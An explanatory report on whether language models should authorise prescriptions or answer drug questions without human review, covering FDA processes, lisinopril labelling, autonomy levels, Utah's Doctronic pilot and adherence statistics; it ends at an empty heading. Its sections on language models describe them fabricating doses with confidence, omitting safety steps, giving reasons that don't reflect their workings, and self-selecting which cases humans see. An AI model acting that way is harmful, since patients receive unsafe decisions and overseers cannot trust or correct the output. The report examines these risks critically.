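# Should language models make pharmaceutical decisions without a human? The arguments for and against full automation in drug information and regulation

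## Who makes decisions about medicines today, and what language models do

A language model is a computer program trained on large amounts of text that produces text in reply to text. Companies and researchers have connected language models to medical databases and used them for tasks that pharmacists, doctors and drug regulators do. Some of these systems advise patients, and in Utah a state pilot allows a chatbot from the company Doctronic to authorise refills of certain medicines for chronic illness, as Pharmacy Times reported in *AI Prescription Refills Spark Debate Over Safety, Oversight, and the Future* (2026). The debate over full automation concerns systems whose output takes effect without a human examining the individual case, before or afterwards. To judge such a system, one has to know which humans examine the case now.

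### One medicine, from application to side-effect report

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the US regulator, first approved lisinopril, a tablet for high blood pressure, in 1988. A company that wants to sell a new drug like this tests it on animals and then on people, in trials that grow from a few dozen participants to as many as 3,000. It then sends the FDA a new drug application, which must include reports on all studies, data and analyses, along with safety updates and the proposed label wording. The company therefore makes the first decisions, about what to test and what to claim, based on evidence it gathered itself.

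The FDA's review is the check on those decisions. According to the FDA's *Review Team Responsibilities*, medical officers review the clinical studies, pharmacologists and toxicologists review the animal studies, statisticians review the trial plans and analyses, and chemists, biologists and microbiologists examine the product's composition, manufacturing controls and batch records. Each reviewer writes an evaluation with conclusions and recommendations, which the FDA says more senior staff then consider. The agency can also ask a committee of outside experts for advice, which it usually follows but doesn't have to. Some inspectors visit the factory, and others visit trial sites to compare what investigators reported to the company with the medical records and laboratory results. By the agency's undated count, it makes 300 to 400 trial-site inspections a year, and in about 3 percent of them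 inspectors find problems serious enough for official action.

The FDA takes 6 to 10 months after receiving a complete application to approve the drug or send the company a letter explaining what is wrong. It approves a drug when it judges that the benefits appear to outweigh the known risks.

The reviewers also settle the label, which is the official description of a medicine's uses, doses, warnings and interactions. It runs to many pages and is written for professionals. *Requirements on content and format of labeling for human prescription drug*, a federal rule in the eCFR (the US government's online edition of its regulations), requires the label to be accurate, free of promotion, and to summarise the scientific information needed for safe and effective use. The company has to update the label when new information makes it inaccurate.

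FDA's *Zestril (lisinopril) tablets, for oral use*, the 2014 revision of one brand's label, gives a starting dose of 10 mg once a day for an adult with high blood pressure and a usual range of 20 to 40 mg after that. The starting dose is 5 mg for an adult who already takes a diuretic, a drug that makes the body shed water and salt. It is also 5 mg for a patient with high blood pressure whose creatinine clearance, a measure of how fast the kidneys filter the blood, is between 10 and 30 millilitres a minute. If the clearance is below 10, the starting dose is 2.5 mg. The label carries a boxed warning, the most prominent kind, that the drug can injure or kill a fetus and that a patient who learns she is pregnant should stop taking it as soon as possible. It also calls for periodic checks of kidney function and blood potassium. RemedyRepack's *Lisinopril tablets, for oral use* (2026), the label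 of a generic version, has the same starting doses and boxed warning.

A drug's label covers patients in general, while the prescriber decides for a particular patient based on that patient's history, blood-pressure readings and test results. Federal law requires a prescription from a licensed practitioner when a drug is unsafe without supervision because of its toxicity, the method of its use or "the collateral measures necessary to its use" (text on govinfo). The blood tests for lisinopril are an obvious example of such measures. The same law also requires the prescriber's authorization for refills (clause quoted in an appeals court opinion on Justia, a legal database).

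In a renewal, a prescriber authorises further supply of a medicine that the patient already takes. Nilesh Desai, chief pharmacy officer at the University of Miami's medical school, described it to Pharmacy Times as "an important clinical checkpoint". Since the last prescription, the patient's kidney function may have declined, or another doctor may have added a drug that interacts badly with this one.

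Pharmacists check the prescriptions that prescribers write. For patients on Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people on low incomes, eCFR's *Prospective drug review* requires states to provide, with some exceptions, for a review before a pharmacy fills each prescription. The review covers seven kinds of problem, including a second drug of the same class, conflicts with the patient's other drugs, diseases or allergies, and a dose outside the set standard. Pharmacists must also offer to counsel patients, and must make a reasonable effort to keep a record of their conditions, allergies and medicines. Pharmacists have to act on the problems they find. New Hampshire Code of Administrative Rules' *Prospective Drug Review*, for instance, requires them to take appropriate steps to avoid or resolve the problem.

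Software already does part of this screening. *Prospective Drug Utilization Review*, from Texas's Health and Human Services Commission, describes an insurance-claims system that looks for the same kinds of problems and sends messages to the dispensing pharmacist. This helps most when a patient uses several pharmacies and none of them has her full record. If the system flags a new lithium prescription for a patient on lisinopril, which can raise lithium to toxic levels, a person still decides whether to call the doctor.

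Some weeks later the patient wants to know whether she can take ibuprofen for a sore back. According to the lisinopril label, the class of painkillers that includes ibuprofen raises the risk of kidney damage and weakens lisinopril's effect on blood pressure. She can ask her pharmacist or doctor, or phone the manufacturer, where medical-information staff answer questions about the company's products from the public and from professionals. These staff typically work from the label and from standard replies that the company has vetted, and they refer questions about a patient's own treatment back to her doctor. Answering the patient's questions is the step in the chain with the weakest check on the individual case, because usually nobody else hears the conversation and the patient acts on what she understood.

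Suppose, finally, that her lips and tongue swell. This reaction, angioedema, can block the airway and has killed patients taking drugs in lisinopril's class. She or her doctor may report it to the company or, as a patient leaflet from the University of New Mexico explains, to MedWatch, the FDA's reporting programme. Under eCFR's *Postmarketing reporting of adverse drug experiences*, the company must promptly review such information from any source, whether or not anyone believes the drug was the cause. If a caller mentions swelling while asking about ibuprofen, the person answering the company's phone must therefore recognise it as a safety report.

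Company staff then judge whether the event was serious and whether it was unexpected. A serious event is one that led to death, danger to life, a hospital stay, lasting disability or a birth defect, or might have done so without treatment. An unexpected event is one that is not on the current label. If the event was both, the company must report it to the FDA within 15 calendar days. Angioedema is on the lisinopril label, so an ordinary case can wait for the company's periodic report, which is due quarterly for three years after approval and yearly after that. Searching the label for a word is not enough to decide whether an event is unexpected. If a label mentions only hepatitis, for example, death of liver tissue counts as unexpected because it is more severe. The company must keep its records for 10 years, and if it fails to keep them or to report, the FDA may withdraw the drug's approval.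 This collection and assessment of reports is called pharmacovigilance, and its findings can change the label that everyone else works from.

### The three kinds of work at issue

Language models have been proposed for three kinds of work in this chain. The first is drug information, which means answering questions from patients and professionals about a medicine's use, dose, interactions, side effects and storage. The output is a statement that somebody still has to act on. The second is authorising supply, which means issuing and renewing prescriptions. The output is permission for a pharmacy to hand over the drug.

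Drug companies and the FDA both do regulatory work. This includes reviewing applications, assessing safety reports and keeping manufacturing records, which document how a factory made each batch. The FDA continues to oversee production, labelling and the reporting of side effects after it approves a drug, according to the Congressional Research Service's *How FDA Approves Drugs and Regulates Their Safety and Effectiveness*.

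A wrong answer to a drug information question about ibuprofen can harm the patient who asked, within days and perhaps without anyone learning why. A mistake in regulation can affect more people, because a wrong dose on a label can reach every patient whose doctor relies on it, but several specialists have months to find the error first.

### How a language model produces an answer

For older, rule-based chatbots, programmers wrote out the possible questions and the path from each one to a reply. *Medication counseling with large language models* (Sabel, Wingren and colleagues, 2026) describes a project that began with such a chatbot, intended to counsel customers in Finnish pharmacies about emergency contraceptive pills. It was too rigid to be of much use because customers do not describe their illnesses in database terms. A person with Crohn's disease, for example, is unlikely to report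 a "severe malabsorption disorder", which is the category that matters for the choice of pill. A language model handles such variation far better because it works with probabilities instead of fixed paths.

The software first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. From all the tokens so far, the model calculates a probability for every token that could come next. The software picks one, adds it to the text and runs the calculation again, until the answer is complete. For a question q and an answer made of the tokens x₁, x₂, … xₙ, the probability of the whole answer is a product:

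P(answer | q) = P(x₁ | q) × P(x₂ | q, x₁) × … × P(xₙ | q, x₁, … xₙ₋₁)

In training, developers adjust the numbers inside the model, often billions of them, to make the token that came next in the training text more probable. Further training favours answers that human raters or automatic tests score well. What the model learned about lisinopril from the training text is spread across these numbers, and the finished model contains no table of doses that an engineer could open and correct.

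A language model can therefore state a false dose in fluent English. Suppose, with invented figures, that after the words "the starting dose of lisinopril is" a model gives "10" a probability of 90 percent, "20" 6 percent and "5" 4 percent. If the software picks among them in proportion to these probabilities, one answer in ten will contain a number other than 10. The software can instead always pick the most likely token, but this can also produce a wrong dose. A patient with weak kidneys should start at 5 mg, yet "10" may still be the most likely continuation if most of the training text concerned ordinary patients. No step in the calculation compares the number with a drug label. Sabel and colleagues note that wrong answers from language models are often worded with full confidence and rarely include an admission of ignorance. Many recent models generate intermediate working before the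 answer, which can catch some of these mistakes, but how many remain has to be measured.

Developers can also use retrieval, in which software searches a collection such as the FDA's labels and copies the passages that seem relevant into the model's input. The model then generates its answer from the question and the passages. Having the correct dose in the input makes the model much more likely to give it, and a reader can check the answer against the passage.

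But new errors become possible. The search may return the dose for children or an old label. The 2014 Zestril label, for example, carries a notice that it may not be the latest one. Sabel and colleagues cite findings that relevant facts become less likely to affect the answer as the input grows, especially facts in the middle. When a customer's allergy resembled several entries in their database, such as potato starch and corn starch, an early version of their system would take the first match, choose none, or reuse the customer's own word. They added a search function that returns the closest entries, and an instruction to ask the customer if more than one fits.

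That search function is a tool, meaning other software that a model can operate. Developers describe the available tools to the model, such as one that looks up a pharmacy record and one that sends a renewal. The model generates a command in the required format, ordinary software executes it, and the result is added to the model's input for the next step. Engineers call a system that works this way an agent. The Finnish prototype divides the counselling among three agents, two of which check the customer's terms separately so that one can catch the other's mistake. The system could still skip a required step when a conversation departed from the script. Sabel and colleagues advise starting with a human in the loop and reducing supervision only as the system proves reliable.

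A language model's mistakes can have different consequences when it has access to tools. If it gives a false dose in a chat window, the reader may doubt it. If the same model can send the prescription renewal, the first person to see the false dose may be the pharmacist, or the patient if software has replaced the pharmacist too.

### Fabrication and omission

A fabrication, which many writers call a hallucination, is a fluent statement by a model that has no basis in the model's sources. For example, a doctor might ask for the starting dose of lisinopril for a man with high blood pressure and a creatinine clearance of 20 millilitres a minute, and the model's answer might be 20 mg once a day. The dose on the label is 5 mg, and nothing on the label supports starting this man on 20 mg.

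An omission error is a failure to mention or do something that safety required. Suppose a woman asks how to take her lisinopril, and the answer gives the right dose and the common side effects (headache, dizziness, cough) but leaves out the periodic blood tests for potassium and kidney function. Omissions like this are hard to catch because every sentence in the answer is true. A reviewer can check a stated dose against the label in seconds, but will notice a missing blood test only if he already has it in mind. A system that renewed her tablets for another year without asking about those tests would also make an omission error.

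Doctors and pharmacists also make both kinds of error, which is a large part of why there are so many checks. The law already allows some of the humans in the chain to be removed. Under eCFR's *Prescription-exemption procedure*, the head of the FDA can exempt a drug from the prescription requirement after finding that it is safe and effective for self-medication, so patients no longer need a prescriber to get it. That decision depends on the drug's properties. Full automation would remove the prescriber even for drugs that still need supervision and have software do the supervising. Similar proposals could extend to pharmacists, companies' medical-information staff and FDA reviewers. At which of these steps, if any, could a company or a regulator remove the human?

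## What makes a decision autonomous

People who call a system autonomous may mean that its output takes effect without anyone's permission, that nobody checks its work, or that its own software determines when a human gets involved. A system can be autonomous in one of these ways and not in the others, so it helps to consider each separately.

How autonomous a decision is depends partly on what the output does. The sentence "ibuprofen can weaken the effect of lisinopril" only gives information. A message recommending that a doctor start her patient on 5 mg of lisinopril still requires the doctor to act, while a renewal that software sends straight to the pharmacy takes effect without her. Autonomy also depends on when a human examines the case, which may be before the output is released, afterward, only if the case falls into a sample, or never. It also matters who decides that a case needs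 a human. A clinic's doctors can rule in advance that they will see every patient with weak kidneys, or the software can sort the patients itself.

### Five levels

Ye, Dineen and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Medical LLMs by Levels of Autonomy*, sort the uses of medical language models into four levels. At L0 a model gives general explanations, such as what an MRI scan is. At L1 it reorganises information, for example by extracting the list of medicines from a discharge note. At L2 it gives a recommendation about a particular patient, and at L3 it operates other software to draft an order for a clinician to sign. The table below combines the answers to the questions above into five levels and lists these four beside them.

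| Level | What the output does | When a human examines the case | Who decides that a case needs a human | Nearest level in Ye and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Information | Informs | When somebody acts on it, if at all | The reader | L0, L1 |
| 2. Recommendation | Recommends | Before acting on it | Nobody has to, because a human handles every case | L2 |
| 3. Review before release | Takes effect once a human approves it | Before release, in every case | People, in advance | L3 |
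| 4. Review after release | Takes effect at once | Later, in every case or a sample | People, who choose what to review | None |
| 5. Full automation | Takes effect at once | Never, unless the system escalates the case | The system, if anybody | None |

Level 4 covers two different arrangements. In one, doctors later check every renewal, so they may catch a mistake in any patient's prescription, though perhaps after the patient has taken the tablets. In the other, they check only a sample. If they check 5 renewals in every 100, the other 95 patients have received fully automated decisions. The clinic can use the sample to estimate how often the system makes mistakes, which may help future patients.

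Ye and colleagues reserve action without approval for the future, and only for low-risk steps that people have approved in advance. *The Path to Self-Evolving Clinical Systems* (2026) includes a fully autonomous level, at which a system would carry out a whole clinical workflow, from checking scan quality to diagnosis and follow-up, and call in a human for exceptions. Few products seem to work this way. In interviews for *The Doctor Will (Still) See You Now* (2026), people in the field described so-called agents that mostly give tightly bounded assistance, and one said "we don't like autonomy here". *The Clinical Trial Pipeline Reveals the Next Wave of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), an analysis of 8,532 registered studies of AI in healthcare, counts 184 trials of closed-loop or adaptive systems, about 2 percent. A stricter label in the same data gives only 6, because the registrations use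 inconsistent wording.

In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) define a system's level of autonomy by the user's role, which runs from operator through collaborator, consultant and approver to observer. They argue that developers choose this level when they design the system, so it does not follow from the model's capability. One hospital could have a doctor approve every prescription renewal that a model drafts, while another lets the same model send renewals without approval, and the model's exam scores would be the same in both.

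### Cases that test the definition

Suppose a man with type 2 diabetes forgot last night's long-acting insulin. He asks a chatbot what to do, and it tells him to inject a double dose tonight, which could push his blood sugar dangerously low. The company may call this drug information, but it doesn't fit Ye and colleagues' L0, which excludes advice tailored to a patient. It looks more like L2, but at that level they expect a clinician to review the recommendation and decide, whereas here the only reviewer is the man who asked because he didn't know what to do.

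The chatbot's answer therefore works as a decision. The same answer sent to a pharmacist would be a recommendation, because she could recognise the mistake. An answer is a decision if nobody able to judge it checks it before someone takes the drug, even if it comes with a disclaimer.

A patient leaflet differs from a chatbot's reply because people write and check the leaflet before patients see it, whereas nobody has checked a reply that a chatbot has just generated. Some patients can judge advice for themselves, however. *Clinical Effectiveness, Safety, and Implementation of Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Insulin Management Systems*, a review of randomised trials, describes one in which adults with type 1 diabetes tried an AI program that suggested mealtime insulin doses. They accepted 78.7 percent of its suggestions, compared with 93.5 percent of those from an ordinary calculator. The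 analysis covered only 33 people, all of whom injected insulin several times a day. For patients like these, an answer about dosing may be a recommendation rather than a decision, but a developer can't assume the same for someone who started insulin last week.

Suppose a doctor signs 300 renewals an hour, or one every twelve seconds. Officially, this is review before release. Twelve seconds may be enough to check the dose, but not to open the patient's record and look for last year's potassium result. Ye and colleagues cite studies in which clinicians ignored software's suggestions or accepted them too readily, though how often reviewers catch errors is a separate question. To examine a case, the doctor needs the relevant facts, time to read them and the power to refuse. Without these, the process is fully automated even though she signs each renewal. This is arguably worse than open automation,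 because others may take her signature as evidence that someone examined the case.

Escalation, in which a system handles the easy cases and passes on the rest, is harder to classify. There is a good argument for it. Ye and colleagues would prefer a system that handles a fifth of the cases with 99 percent accuracy to one that handles four-fifths with 80 percent accuracy. In 1,000 cases, the first would make 2 mistakes in the 200 it handled, and the second would make 160 in 800.

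But someone or something has to pick out the easy cases. *Tiered Agentic Oversight* (2025) describes a healthcare system in which layers of AI agents check each other's reasoning and call in a clinician when a case meets preset conditions. The agents often requested human review even when their confidence was above 0.90 out of 1, mostly because they had rated the case as high or critical risk. That is sensible, but a clinician would not see a dangerous case that the agents had rated as routine.

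*Artificial Intelligent Disobedience* (2025) places systems that decide when to hand control back to a human at the third of five levels, which it calls limited autonomy. That rating seems too low for this report, because when such a system keeps a patient's case, no human examines it and the decision for that patient is fully automated.

Suppose a clinic receives 10,000 renewal requests, 200 of them need a doctor, and the system escalates 180 of those. The other 20 go through without a doctor seeing them. If doctors check a random 5 percent of the renewals the system handled itself, they can expect to find one of the 20. One case is little evidence, but without the sample the clinic would have to learn about all 20 from patients.

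### Software that already decides

Software without a language model already makes some decisions about doses. In a closed-loop insulin pump, a sensor under the skin measures glucose every few minutes, an algorithm calculates how much insulin is needed, and the pump delivers it. No clinician examines the individual adjustments. The FDA has cleared one such algorithm, SmartAdjust, for people with type 2 diabetes. In the study the agency describes, participants' blood sugar control was better than before the study, and none had a serious adverse event related to the technology. Because participants were compared only with their earlier selves, some of the improvement may have come from taking part.

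Under a refill protocol, a clinic's doctors agree in advance on the conditions for renewing a drug, and staff or software renew any request that meets them. For lisinopril, the conditions might be a visit within the past year and recent potassium and kidney results within set limits. The doctors have decided for a class of patients, so nobody needs to decide about an individual patient unless a condition isn't met.

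The FDA has also accepted, in principle, that software can decide who gets a drug. Its final rule of December 2024, *Nonprescription Drug Product With an Additional Condition for Nonprescription Use*, covers drugs whose labels alone can't tell consumers enough to choose or use them safely. A company may sell such a drug without a prescription if it adds a step that makes up for the label's limits. In the agency's example, a customer who wants the fictitious Drug X fills in a questionnaire on the company's website. A program then uses her answers to calculate her risk of a serious side effect and determine whether she may buy the drug.

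The legal argument depends on the "collateral measures" that can make a drug prescription-only. The FDA reasons that some of these measures no longer need a practitioner because technology can make the necessary evaluation. It also rejected requests to make customers consult a pharmacist first, saying this would restrict access without being needed for safe use. If a company adds a step such as this evaluation, it must show that the label alone is insufficient and that consumers choose or use the drug correctly with the added step. The FDA expects the company's studies to include people with limited literacy. After approval, the company must report any failure of the added step.

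So far this is a precedent more in law than in practice. The rule was due to take effect in January 2025, but the FDA delayed it to 27 May after a presidential memorandum on new regulations, as Livornese (2025) explains in *No ACNU Yet; Effective Date Delayed Again*. The agency had not approved any drug under it by late July 2026, according to its web page of the same title. RAPS's *FDA officials tout open door policy* mentions statins, which lower cholesterol, and drugs for high blood pressure among the likely candidates. HBW Insight's *Statin In Technology-Assisted OTC Study May Be First To Take 'Fail-First' Step* describes a study, completed in 2024, in which consumers used an online application to choose a prescription statin accurately and then took it safely.

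The closest precedent to a language model is a voice assistant for insulin. *Use of Voice-Based Conversational Artificial Intelligence for Basal Insulin Prescription Management* (Nayak, Vakili and colleagues, 2023) reports a randomised trial at four Stanford primary care clinics between March 2021 and December 2022. The 32 participants had type 2 diabetes and needed to start or adjust once-daily, long-acting insulin. Sixteen received usual care. For each of the others, a clinician chose a starting dose, a target range for blood sugar before breakfast and instructions for changing the dose. The patient then spent about two minutes a day reporting blood sugar readings and recent insulin use to the assistant through an Amazon smart speaker, and the assistant told the patient what dose to take next.

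Patients with the assistant took a median of 15 days to reach their optimal dose. Fewer than half of the usual-care group had reached theirs when the trial ended after 56 days. By then 13 of the 16 patients with the assistant had their blood sugar under control, compared with 4 of the 16 in usual care. Neither group had a severe episode of low blood sugar, and both had similar numbers of milder episodes (11 and 10).

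The assistant changed doses an average of 7.3 times per patient, compared with 1.6 in the usual-care group, although patients in both groups saw a clinician about equally often. Nothing in these results suggests that it chose better doses than a doctor would have. A nurse who phoned every day might have done as well, but the trial didn't test that. The trial was also very small, and most of the data came from patients' own reports. Blood sugar rose in the usual-care group, which Nayak and colleagues say may have exaggerated the assistant's benefit.

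The assistant followed fixed rules taken from medical guidelines. Nayak and colleagues write that they did not design the technology to let AI decide dose changes independently, but no clinician approved the individual changes. Clinicians could see the data as it came in, and they adjusted the protocol for 4 of the 16 patients. This counts as review after release if a clinician looked at the data, and as full automation within a protocol if no clinician did.

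The trial was the starting point for a product called UpDoc, according to the chronology in Innolitics' *First FDA-Cleared AI Agent and LLM Enabled Device Confirmed*. On 25 June 2026 its maker announced what it describes as the first FDA-cleared software of its kind to use language models that talk to patients, the law firm McGuireWoods reported in *A Pathway for Clinical AI Developers Opens* (2026). The language model handles the conversation, while a fixed algorithm sets the dose, according to Steptoe's *The FDA Cleared Its First Patient-Facing LLM*.

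According to the FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* for UpDoc, a clinician sets each patient's type of insulin, starting and maximum doses, blood sugar targets and the algorithm for adjusting the dose. The FDA relied on UpDoc's equivalence to an older insulin-dosing device, along with software documentation and usability studies. The summary lists no clinical study and does not use the term "language model". The company may later make certain changes, such as adding languages, under a plan the FDA has authorised. The dosing logic must stay deterministic, meaning the same inputs always produce the same dose.

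### What a language model keeps

These precedents are tractable because the task is narrow, the inputs are mostly measurements, people can read the rules, and the software has known limits. Not every precedent has all four features. Drug X's program, for example, relies on customers' answers, so if a customer misremembers her blood pressure, it will miscalculate her risk.

Developers can keep a language model's task narrow by restricting its tools, for example so that it can only renew prescriptions for blood pressure tablets. They have much less control over what patients tell it. A woman renewing her lisinopril may mention that her lips swelled last week, and a fixed questionnaire might have no box for that. The model's ability to handle a wider range of information could be an advantage over the older software, provided that it reliably treats the remark as a reason to stop the renewal.

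A language model can use measured inputs too, if developers connect it to a glucose meter or a laboratory record. But it also turns conversation into data, which can introduce errors. A patient might say that his reading was "about one-forty, or no, that was yesterday". If the model passes 140 to the dosing algorithm as today's reading, the dose will be based on the wrong number even if the algorithm works correctly. UpDoc can receive readings directly from a meter, which removes this risk for the readings but not for what the patient says about missed doses or symptoms.

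The clearest loss when a language model makes the decision itself is that there are no fixed rules to check. An engineer can test a dosing algorithm just above and below each threshold, and a doctor can read it and object, but neither can do this with the billions of numbers inside a model. Ye and colleagues cite medical comparisons in which changing the question's format or the instructions considerably changed the models' answers. Asking the model for its reasons doesn't solve the problem. Ye and colleagues also cite studies in which the stated reasons were plausible but did not match what had produced the answer. Testers have to estimate the error rate from a sample of cases, and the estimate may not hold for patients unlike those in the sample.

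The model's limits are also harder to know. A fixed program can stop at its maximum dose, but a language model may answer a question well outside its competence. Ye and colleagues report that simple measures of a model's confidence track its errors only weakly. Developers can enforce some limits with ordinary software outside the model that blocks any dose above the maximum or any renewal without a recent potassium result, but this catches only the errors that somebody foresaw.

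UpDoc's design keeps most of these features because fixed software sets the dose and the language model handles the conversation. If fixed rules can settle a case, there is little reason to have a language model decide it. The case for using one would be stronger for patients whom the rules handle badly, such as a woman who has borderline kidney results, a new drug from another doctor and a good explanation for missing her blood test. A refill protocol would send her to a human.

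## The main argument for removing the human, and the main argument against

The woman with borderline kidney results would be a difficult case for any software. Most of the public argument is about an easier case, a patient who has taken the same statin for years, feels well and needs more tablets. In January 2026 Utah announced that Doctronic's system would renew prescriptions for such patients. The company's founders and several groups of doctors have since disagreed about whether a human needs to look at each request.

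### The argument for removing the human

Pavelle and Oskowitz (2026), in *The Status Quo Is the Biggest Risk*, reject the idea that medicine will always need a human in the loop. Matt Pavelle and Adam Oskowitz founded Doctronic and run it together, so they have a commercial interest in the answer. Step by step, their argument is:

1. The present system harms patients through errors, delays and high costs.
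2. On some narrow tasks, a language model makes no more errors than the people it would replace.
3. On those tasks, a human check adds delay and prevents little harm.
4. So the human check on those tasks should go.

The founders compare their system, which they don't claim is perfect, with what patients have now, which for some means going without medicine because they can't get a renewal in time. They accept that doctors matter for complex diagnoses and changing conditions, but argue that some tasks don't need a doctor, such as renewing a statin for a stable patient. They cite Bob Wachter, chair of medicine at the University of California, San Francisco, who has said he would let AI renew his own statin prescription. Oskowitz went further in an interview with Politico, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah*, calling the system "infinitely safer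 than a human doctor", which could be true only if the system never harmed anyone.

Utah hopes faster renewals will reduce missed doses, hospital visits and spending, according to its Department of Commerce's *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026). *Utah's AI Prescription Experiment Faces Resistance From the Medical Establishment*, an article in the libertarian magazine Reason, presents doctors' objections as an obstacle to affordable care. Some doctors are also relaxed about using AI for renewals. Lance Downing, who practises at Stanford, told the trade magazine Managed Healthcare Executive that he did not consider it necessarily risky (*Doctronic's AI for prescription renewals gets OK from Utah, stirs some debate*, 2026).

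To justify removing the human, the founders need to show that the human check causes much of the delay and catches few dangerous mistakes. Showing that the present system harms patients is not enough on its own, because a slow check can still prevent more harm than it causes.

### The argument for keeping the human

No single group has stated the whole of the opposing argument, but together the critics' objections amount to this:

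1. Errors with medicines are sometimes grave, and a model can repeat one error across many patients.
2. Present evidence cannot rule such errors out.
3. The human does work that accuracy scores do not measure.
4. Someone must be answerable for the decision.
5. So the human should stay.

A model's mistakes differ from a doctor's most in how widely they can be repeated. A doctor who has forgotten that lisinopril interacts with lithium endangers only her own patients, but a model that misses the same interaction could renew lisinopril for every patient on lithium who uses the service.

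The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state in April to suspend the pilot immediately. The board had learned of the agreement only after the system was in use. In its letter, it wrote that "each refill requires reassessment and clinical decision-making" and accused the state of letting AI or financial motives override patient safety. Alan Smith, the family physician who chairs the board, told the Wall Street Journal that he worried about who would be liable if a refill caused harm.

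John Whyte, chief executive of the American Medical Association (AMA), the largest US doctors' organisation, called AI's potential limitless but warned that "without physician input, it also poses serious risks to patients and physicians alike" (quoted in Straight Arrow News, *Paging Dr. Algorithm*). The Utah Academy of Family Physicians considers human involvement still necessary, and Robert Steinbrook of Public Citizen, a consumer group, called the pilot a dangerous first step. Doctors also have an interest in the outcome, since renewals are part of their work.

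Three questions need separate evidence: how accurate the models are, how many mistakes a reviewer catches, and who is responsible for the mistakes the reviewer misses. The claims about benefit and about what happens at a renewal are easier to check.

### Where the 125,000 deaths come from

Pavelle and Oskowitz write, without naming a source, that 125,000 people die each year from not taking medicines as prescribed (non-adherence). In KevinMD's *The unstoppable momentum of a medical fact with no source* (2022), the neurosurgeon Katrina Firlik describes looking for the source after she started a company to improve adherence. She followed the citations back to a federal report on causes of death, which did not mention non-adherence. It can't be listed as a cause on a death certificate. She put the number in her company's pitch anyway, because respected journals and her competitors used it. She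 has since dropped it, although she suspects the true number is higher.

The death figure dates back at least to *Medication Regimens* (1990), a review by the US health department's Office of Inspector General of why elderly people don't follow prescriptions. *Medication Regimens* applies the figure only to treatment for cardiovascular disease and cites a 1988 article by Peter Lamy in *The Maryland Pharmacist*. The same sentence puts hospitalisations at "several thousand". It would be strange for so many patients to die after neglecting their heart drugs and so few to be hospitalised first.

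Later writers dropped the restriction to heart disease. The American Heart Association's *Medication Adherence and CVD Fact Sheet* attributes about 125,000 preventable deaths a year to non-adherence in general, and AJMC (2026), a journal on managed care, repeated the number in May. These sources apply an estimate of heart disease deaths in the 1980s, unchanged, to all diseases today. The number should not count as evidence in the argument, though non-adherence may still kill many people.

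Even a careful new estimate would have to account for the "healthy adherer" effect, described in *The Benefits and Risks of Adherence to Medical Therapy* by Scialli, Saavedra and Fugh-Berman. People who take their tablets faithfully may also eat better, exercise more and wear seat belts. In one study of diabetic patients, 4.0 percent of those who kept up their medication died, compared with 5.9 percent of the others, a difference of about a third. But across eight trials, patients who faithfully took a placebo had 44 percent lower mortality than those who didn't. A placebo contains no drug, so the difference in deaths among the diabetic patients may have little to do with their medicine.

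### The $100 billion and the 30 percent

In the state's press release, Oskowitz says non-adherence causes over $100 billion a year in avoidable medical expenses. Similar figures go back to at least 1994, when Task Force for Compliance's *Noncompliance with Medications* estimated the cost at up to $100 billion, including lost productivity as well as healthcare. The American Heart Association's estimate, reported in 1999 in Pharmaceutical Executive's *Organizations tackle compliance issue*, was $100 billion and also included productivity. If Oskowitz's figure comes from these estimates, the wording has changed from "up to" to "over", and lost productivity, which is partly a cost to employers, is now counted as a medical expense.

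A newer range, $100 billion to $289 billion, comes from a 2012 review of ways to improve adherence. Pharmacy Times' *Does Nonadherence Really Cost the Health Care System $300 Billion Annually?* notes that the review took the range from earlier papers, the latest from 2009. Companies that sell adherence products and drug companies have an obvious reason to repeat such figures. Scialli and colleagues quote an industry article that estimated drug companies' lost revenue at $637 billion a year.

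The share of this cost that comes from renewals matters more to the argument for removing the human than the total does. Pavelle told Managed Healthcare Executive that the inability to get a prescription renewed "is thought to account for about 30%" of it. That would be $30 billion a year. Neither he nor the article says who made this estimate or how.

The nearest evidence is a survey of 400 consumers in *When patients need a prescription renewed, the waiting is the hardest part*, published by DrFirst, which sells prescribing software. Twenty-seven percent said they had run out of medicine in the previous 12 months while waiting for a renewal. If that is even roughly right, the problem is common, but the survey didn't measure how many doses people missed or what harm followed. Someone who waits two days for tablets once a year still takes more than 99 percent of them, far more than someone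 who stops in March because the tablets cause dizziness. The 30 percent figure is a guess until somebody measures both kinds of lapse.

### Why patients stop taking medicines

Many patients never start the medicines they are prescribed. Fischer, Stedman and Lii (2010), in *Primary medication non-adherence*, analysed nearly 200,000 electronic prescriptions and found that patients left more than 20 percent of them unfilled. The British Pharmacological Society's *Many Patients Do Not Obtain Medications When First Prescribed* reports that 17.6 percent of 2.9 million prescriptions in Catalonia went unfilled. These patients already had a doctor's permission, so getting it faster would not have helped them.

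Cost is a large part of why patients in the United States don't take their medicines as prescribed. Scialli and colleagues describe a survey of more than 22,000 people aged 55 or over in 11 rich countries. Almost 17 percent of the Americans reported not taking medicines as prescribed because of the cost, compared with between 0.7 and 3.6 percent in the five countries with the lowest rates, which included France and the United Kingdom. Other patients dislike the side effects, doubt that the drug works or think they no longer need it. In one study, only 28 percent of patients with type 2 diabetes believed their medication could reduce the risk of complications.

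Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, makes this objection to the Utah pilot in a paper with Glenn Cohen and Ravi Parikh. Automated renewal alone can't fix high prices, side effects, complicated regimens or a poor understanding of the treatment, according to the summary in Technology Networks' *Autonomous AI Prescription Renewals Raise Clinical and Legal Concerns*. Gerke grants that automated renewal may meaningfully improve adherence in certain cases.

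Cheap renewals might help with cost a little more than this suggests. *The Association Between Patient Out-of-Pocket Medical Costs and Medication Adherence* (2026) examined patients in Medicare Advantage, the privately run version of the public insurance scheme for older Americans, and found that those with high out-of-pocket medical costs were less likely to take their medicines as prescribed. A renewal service that charges a few dollars would remove one of those costs for patients who otherwise pay for an appointment just to get a renewal. But the study found only an association and did not test such a service.

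A missed dose is not always a failure, either. AJMC reports that conventional measures count patients as non-adherent during some pauses that their clinicians ordered. Some patients are also better off stopping a harmful drug, and renewing it promptly makes them worse off. Scialli and colleagues cite an analysis of trials of drugs to suppress irregular heartbeats, in which the odds of death were almost three times as high among patients who took the drugs faithfully as among those who did not.

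### Doctors' time and the price of a renewal

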